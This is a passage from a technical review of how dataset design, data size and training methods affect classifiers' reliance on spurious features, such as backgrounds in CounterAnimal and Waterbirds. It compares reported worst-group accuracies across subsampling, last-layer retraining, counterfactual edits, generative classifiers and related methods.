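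#### Data volume, data quality and model size

Increasing LAION from 400 million to two billion pairs reduced the drop by 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 points for ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues concluded that more data does not necessarily make CLIP more robust, perhaps because a larger collection has the same biases. Their result is expected if the larger collection has the same proportion of counterexamples.

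Filtering made more difference. DataComp is smaller than the LAION collection of two billion pairs, but its developers filtered it more strictly. Models trained on DataComp had drops 3.9 and 6.6 points smaller than the same models trained on that LAION collection. Larger models also had smaller drops. Among models trained on the two billion LAION pairs, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14.

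Filtering and size also raise accuracy on the easy photographs, so the smaller drops don't by themselves show that either one weakens the shortcut. ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp has about the same easy accuracy as ViT-L/14 trained on the smaller LAION set, and their drops are 16.1 and 17.6 points. A good part of the improvement therefore looks like hard accuracy rising with easy accuracy along a line, similar to the one Miller and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness. Whether the shortcut is weaker or the model is more accurate overall may not matter much to a user, since the largest LAION model identifies 77% of the hard photographs and the smallest in the table about 53%.

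Larger CLIP models did better, but Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite on Waterbirds and CelebA, where large models memorised the rare training images and did worse on new ones. Memorising is much harder with two billion images, so a larger CLIP model may instead use its capacity to recognise animals better. No experiment here tests that explanation directly.

Wang and colleagues also tested MiniGPT4 and LLaVA-1.5, which connect CLIP's image network to a language model, on an easier task with 20 possible answers. MiniGPT4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7%, a loss of about a sixth of its correct answers, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, a loss of about a quarter. Both drops are smaller than CLIP's in percentage points, but both models also started from a lower accuracy. They are early systems, so their scores don't show how accurate the multimodal models available in 2026 are.

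### What an average trend can hide

Improving a model's ordinary accuracy also improves its average accuracy on a test set after a shift, as the accuracy line suggests, but it does not necessarily improve accuracy on every part of that test set.

Suppose a shifted test set has 1,000 photographs, and in 100 of them the background points to the wrong class.

| | Correct among the 900 others | Correct among the 100 misleading ones | Overall accuracy |
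| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 630 | 50 | 68% |
| Newer model | 720 | 30 | 75% |

The newer model scores seven points higher overall but 20 points lower on the 100 photographs with misleading backgrounds. If a series of models followed this pattern, their overall scores would lie on a rising line while their scores on those photographs fell. The line would look like proof that shortcuts do no harm on this test, even though the models were relying on them more.

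Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) found subsets of this kind, on which the most accurate models do worst. A high correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores spurious features. Taken as a whole, the hard photographs in CounterAnimal are not such a subset, because the models that do best on easy backgrounds mostly do best on hard ones too. The opposite trend could still hold for individual animals, since the published accuracies are averages over all 45.

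Worst-group accuracy would reveal the pattern in the table if someone had labelled the misleading backgrounds, which is hard to do for web-scale data. Wang and colleagues labelled backgrounds by hand for the more than 13,000 photographs in CounterAnimal, but nobody has a list of all the contexts that predict a class in a collection of two billion images.

### Models that differ in several ways at once

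The most useful comparison in CounterAnimal for judging the effect of dataset composition may be between two models of equal size, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M. Both learned from about 400 million image-text pairs, and both score 73.1% on easy photographs. On hard photographs, OpenAI's model scores 56.6% and the LAION model 52.2%. The number of images can't explain this difference, so the choice of images is a plausible cause.

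OpenAI has not released its training data, so nobody outside the company can count how many of its polar bear images show the animal on grass, or check whether it has more counterexamples than LAION or just clearer captions. Nguyen and colleagues note that the companies behind several other prominent image–text models also keep their training data internal. Such models often also differ in design, filtering and length of training, so ranking the finished models can't show which difference made one better.

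Experiments that retrain CLIP after a single change to its data provide stronger evidence than comparisons between released models, even though they are smaller. Nguyen and colleagues mostly used 15 million pairs, and the study that removed whole styles used at most 57 million. That study argues that its result should hold for larger collections because the loss was stable over a fourteenfold range of sizes. Extending it to 400 million pairs or more is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Only companies can run such experiments on their private collections.

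## Trials that set the design of a dataset against its size

Retraining CLIP on an altered web collection costs too much for most researchers, but the benchmarks with known confounders are small enough for the same kind of experiment. A researcher can keep the number of examples fixed, or reduce it, and change only which examples the classifier learns from.

### Discarding data until the groups are equal

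Sagawa and colleagues balanced Waterbirds and CelebA by discarding images until every combination of class and spurious feature was equally common. For Waterbirds, this left only 56 images in each of the four groups.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this method, subsampling, with ordinary training on all the data and with three alternatives:

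- Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples from every group equally often.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight to the groups with the highest error.
- Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training. It trains one classifier briefly, then trains another on data in which the first one's mistakes appear many times.

Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the experiments included two text datasets. In MNLI, the spurious feature was a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies a contradiction. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, and those that mention a gender, religion or other identity are more often toxic. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

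| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Subsampling gained 5.3 points on average over ordinary training, although it used less than 5% of each of Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI, according to the published group counts. Group DRO was clearly better than subsampling only on MNLI. In that dataset, 7% of the sentence pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so balancing the groups discards about 96% of the data to remove a cue that most pairs lack. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the loss of data cancels the benefit of balancing.

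The cow example of geometric skew suggests why discarding data can help. If we keep only as many cows on grass as there are on beaches, we will probably discard the very faint ones, and the classifier will no longer need the background. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a similar result for max-margin classifiers when extreme examples are common. Reweighting leaves the faint cows in the data, so it depends on early stopping and other limits on how closely the network fits them. Without strong limits, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and by 1.5 with subsampling.

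All the figures in the table depend on a validation set with group labels, which Idrissi and colleagues used to choose the training settings. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to about 68% for subsampling and 58% for ordinary training. Ordinary training with a group-labelled validation set (73.5%) therefore did better than a balanced training set without one.

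Based on their results, Idrissi and colleagues question the advice to collect more data when accuracy on the worst group matters. But their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, or on books and Wikipedia, so training on the 224 bird photographs only had to adapt features learned from a far larger collection. They also concede that the benchmarks may be too easy.

### Retraining only the last layer

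The last layer of a network weights and adds up the features computed by earlier layers, and the total decides the class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way on all the confounded data. They then replaced only the last layer and trained the new one on a small held-out set with groups of equal size.

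| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature is useful. The worst-group figures before retraining are lower than those Idrissi and colleagues report for ordinary training, probably because nobody used group labels to tune these networks. So part of the gain comes from having group labels at all.

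The method works because the networks had already learned the core features but gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training networks on several versions of Waterbirds and testing them on the usual images and on images of birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, birds on grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
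| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without counterexamples recognised birds on grey almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. Pretraining on ImageNet must have helped, so the researchers repeated the test without it, on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The object always matched the class. When the digit also matched the class in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could identify the object almost as accurately as a network trained on the objects alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked for objects that were other digits or clothes, but not for cars and trucks. A few counterexamples may therefore be enough for a network to learn a difficult core feature, even if it then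 gives that feature little weight.

Special training methods seem to work mainly by changing the last layer's weights. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO, one such method. After they retrained the last layer, accuracy was 91.1% with ordinary training and 90.0% with group DRO. Across six datasets, no special method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layer was retrained. Better pretraining and a newer network made more difference, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 97%.

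This suggests that a network can learn the core features from a large dataset, even a confounded one, and that a small balanced dataset can then be used to set their weights.

### Dividing a collection budget among groups

Developers who have yet to collect their data can choose how many examples to take from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error on group g as

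σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples from that group and n is the total. Only the group's own examples reduce the first term, while any example reduces the second. The last term remains however much data there is.

If σ_g is the same for every group, the average error is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to γ_g^(1/(1+p)), where γ_g is its share of the population. Small groups then make up a larger share of the data than of the population. The table covers a case where 10% of patients have portable scans, p is 1 and the first term is 10/n_g. It leaves out the other two terms.

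| Collection | Portable scans | Other scans | Error on portable scans | Error on other scans | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 scans, population shares | 100 | 900 | 10% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 scans, best allocation | 250 | 750 | 4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 2,500 scans, population shares | 250 | 2,250 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Changing the mix of 1,000 scans helps patients with portable scans as much as adding 1,500 scans in the original proportions, but the larger dataset is better for all other patients.

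Weighting existing examples is a weaker substitute for changing how many come from each group. Rolf and colleagues prove that, for almost any set of weights, some other allocation of the same number of examples among groups estimates the same weighted error with less variance. In their experiments, weighting helped under-represented groups, but less than a better allocation did. They also found that a small first sample can guide how to collect the rest.

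In their formula, examples from other groups never do harm. In hospital data they can, which is why Compton and colleagues tried balancing disease rates and Shen and colleagues tried choosing similar hospitals. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share of the training data is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others, and proposes predicting which case applies from how well a network's internal values separate the groups.

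### Edited examples

If counterexamples are hard to find, people can write them. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, changing no more than necessary. The editors don't need to know what the confounder is. If horror films mostly get bad reviews, for example, the word "horror" predicts a bad review, but it no longer predicts the label once every horror review also has an edited version with the opposite label. Editing the lesion in every scan would have the same effect in the two-cue example, because the background would match the label in 95% of the originals and 5% of the edited copies, or half of all the scans.

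The table gives results for a small text network.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The combined training set is larger, which may explain some of the improvement. The edited test reviews also came from the same pool of workers as the edited training reviews, so the 92.0% is weak evidence of performance on other text. Each review took about five minutes to edit, and the whole study, including its work on sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

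Later tests on text from other sources gave mixed results. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute this to a lack of variety in the edits. Suppose one sentence describes two children eating a pizza, and workers always create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier can then learn to use only the verbs, and miss the contradiction when the second sentence mentions three children. A core feature that nobody edits stays the same when the label changes, just as a spurious one does. They prove that, in a simplified linear model, edits do more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal.

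They tested this by training RoBERTa on 1,400 sentence pairs, either all unedited or half of them made with one kind of edit.

| Training pairs | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on changed negations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| With inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| With replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on either kind of edit raised accuracy on similar edits and lowered it on the others. On a question-answering dataset, the edits transferred better. When Joshi and He kept the training set the same size but mixed in more kinds of edit, accuracy rose on MNLI, which the workers had not edited. The advantage of edited pairs over unedited ones shrank as more edited pairs were added, perhaps because the workers kept making the same kinds of change. The edits also strengthened two shortcuts already in the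 data, word overlap and negation.

Language models may supply some of the missing variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used one to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings its rewrites improved sentiment classification more than human edits did.

### Generated backgrounds

Changing the context while keeping the object is easier with photographs. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) isolated the object in each training image and used an image generator to give it four new backgrounds. They then trained a network to produce similar representations for different versions of the same object, and finished with group DRO.

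| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, the method's worst-group accuracy is practically the same as that of last-layer retraining, which requires no new images. It is clearly higher only on MetaShift. With the extra images but without the stage that matches versions of the same object, the network scored 89.6% on Waterbirds, less than group DRO scored on the original photographs. The method also needs a context that software can cut away, whereas a scanner's contrast affects the lungs as much as the rest of an X-ray.

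### Special training methods for several sources

Developers with data from several sources can use the differences between the sources in training, as invariant risk minimisation does, instead of pooling all the data. Two large sets of trials compared such methods with pooling: DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), and WILDS, by Koh and colleagues (2021). *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), summarises both. In DomainBed, which covered 15 methods and seven image collections, no method consistently did significantly better than pooling. In WILDS, neither of two such methods improved on pooling on any of seven real datasets, and both were more than ten points worse on the Camelyon17 tissue images.

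DomainBed also casts doubt on these methods' success with coloured digits. Most of the gain vanished when researchers could not use the test images to choose the training settings. Developers rarely have data from the new environment to use for this.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods, including plain pooling, on chest X-rays from four sites and intensive-care records from four regions. On the X-rays, the other seven methods brought no consistent gain over pooling. The researchers then planted confounders in the clinical data. For example, they added a copy of the correct answer with errors introduced at a different rate in each training region and at a rate of 90% in the test. Some of the seven methods did slightly better than pooling on the intensive-care records, but only when the planted correlation was strong.

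Pooling looks better in these trials than the theory suggests, but only relative to the alternatives, and a method that matches all its competitors can still rely on a shortcut.

### Generative classifiers

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, left the data unchanged and changed what the network learns from it. An ordinary classifier estimates P(y|x), the probability of each class given the image. If it can predict the class of most bird photos from the background, it has little left to learn from those photos. A generative classifier models P(x|y), the probability of the whole image given the class, and applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each class, so it has to model the bird as well as the background.

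Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch and tuned it without group labels. In the table, "after the shift" refers to results on the worst group, except for Camelyon17, where it refers to results on a new hospital. For FMoW, a set of satellite images, the worst group is the worst region in later years.

| Dataset | Ordinary, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Ordinary, after the shift | Generative, after the shift |
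| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better after the shift on all five datasets. On CelebA, though, simply balancing the two classes brought an ordinary classifier to 68.9%, and on CivilComments the gain came with an 11-point drop on familiar data. For images, the two kinds of classifier also had different architectures, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

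A generative classifier would not solve the two-cue example. Given enough scans from the original hospital, it would learn how reliable each cue is there, and by Bayes' rule it would still follow the background when the cues conflict. Generative training can help when the core feature is the more consistent one, as the bird is in Waterbirds. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that these classifiers tend to rely on the features that agree with the label most often.

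### Selecting a smaller dataset automatically

To save computation, developers can train on a selected part of a dataset. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measured how such selection affects worst-group accuracy on ten confounded datasets. When they trained on smaller and smaller random parts of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of the images has the same group proportions as the whole, but only five or six images from the smallest group.

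This result is also evidence in favour of size, because accuracy on the worst group improves as the dataset grows in the same proportions.

Many selection methods score each example by its difficulty. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that scores based on a network's errors or uncertainty tend to rate counterexamples as difficult, so keeping only the easy examples would remove them. Scores based on the features of a pretrained network hardly distinguished counterexamples from other examples on the more realistic datasets, and were less likely to make the confounding worse. Even training on a subset with weaker confounding did not reliably improve performance on the worst group. Examples can also be difficult for other reasons, such as poor quality, and the network may learn little from those examples.

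Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, score the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately. They train one network with extra weight on the easiest examples, so that it learns mainly the background, and then a second that concentrates on what the first can't predict. They report that training on 10% of Waterbirds, selected with these scores and without group labels, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points. The method depends on networks learning the spurious feature faster than the core one. If a disease were easier to recognise than the scanner, the first network would learn the disease, and the method would treat it as the spurious feature.

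### Correction with few counterexamples

Researchers often test corrections with more counterexamples in the validation set than a developer would have. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five methods with little data and very strong confounding in both the training and validation sets. The three methods that use explanations of the classifier's decisions generally did better than the other two, group DRO and last-layer retraining.

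The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates slightly altered images that would flip the classifier's decision and adds them to the training data. It was also the only method that did not need group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to replace human labels with a program that clusters images by the regions a network relies on, but the program worked poorly on complex features and very small groups.

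They also found that having so few counterexamples made the choice between models or training settings unreliable. If the smallest group has five validation images, an accuracy of 80% on that group has a standard error of about 18 points, so a developer can't tell a good setting from a mediocre one. The shortage also limits last-layer retraining, because its balanced set can contain only as many images per group as the smallest group has.

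### What developers must know beforehand

| Remedy | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Subsampling, reweighting, group DRO | The confounder, and group labels for the training and validation data |
| Last-layer retraining | The confounder, and group labels for a small set that includes counterexamples |
| Planned allocation | The groups that matter, and a way to collect examples from each |
| Edited examples | People who know everything that determines the class and can vary it |
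| Generated backgrounds | Which part of the image is context, and group labels in the version by Yadav and colleagues |
| Special methods for several sources | The source of each example, and sources in which the confounder behaves differently |
| Generative classifiers | No knowledge of the confounder, but a core feature that predicts the label more consistently |
| Selection by separate difficulty scores | No group labels, but a spurious feature that networks learn faster than the core one |

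Developers who have a labelled sample from the setting where a classifier will be used might not need to identify the confounder. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a concurrent study that got strong results by training the last layer directly on data from the new setting. Such a sample prepares the classifier only for that setting.

These requirements are the main argument for plain scaling. Li and colleagues object that methods which identify and label spurious features take a lot of manual work, don't scale well and may fail where people don't understand what a network has learned. A hospital might know that its portable scanner is a spurious cue but not know about twenty weaker cues that together affect the classifier's output more than the lesion does. Developers can add data without listing these cues, but the new data must contain counterexamples. Developers who can't label any groups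 also can't directly check whether accuracy on the worst group has improved.
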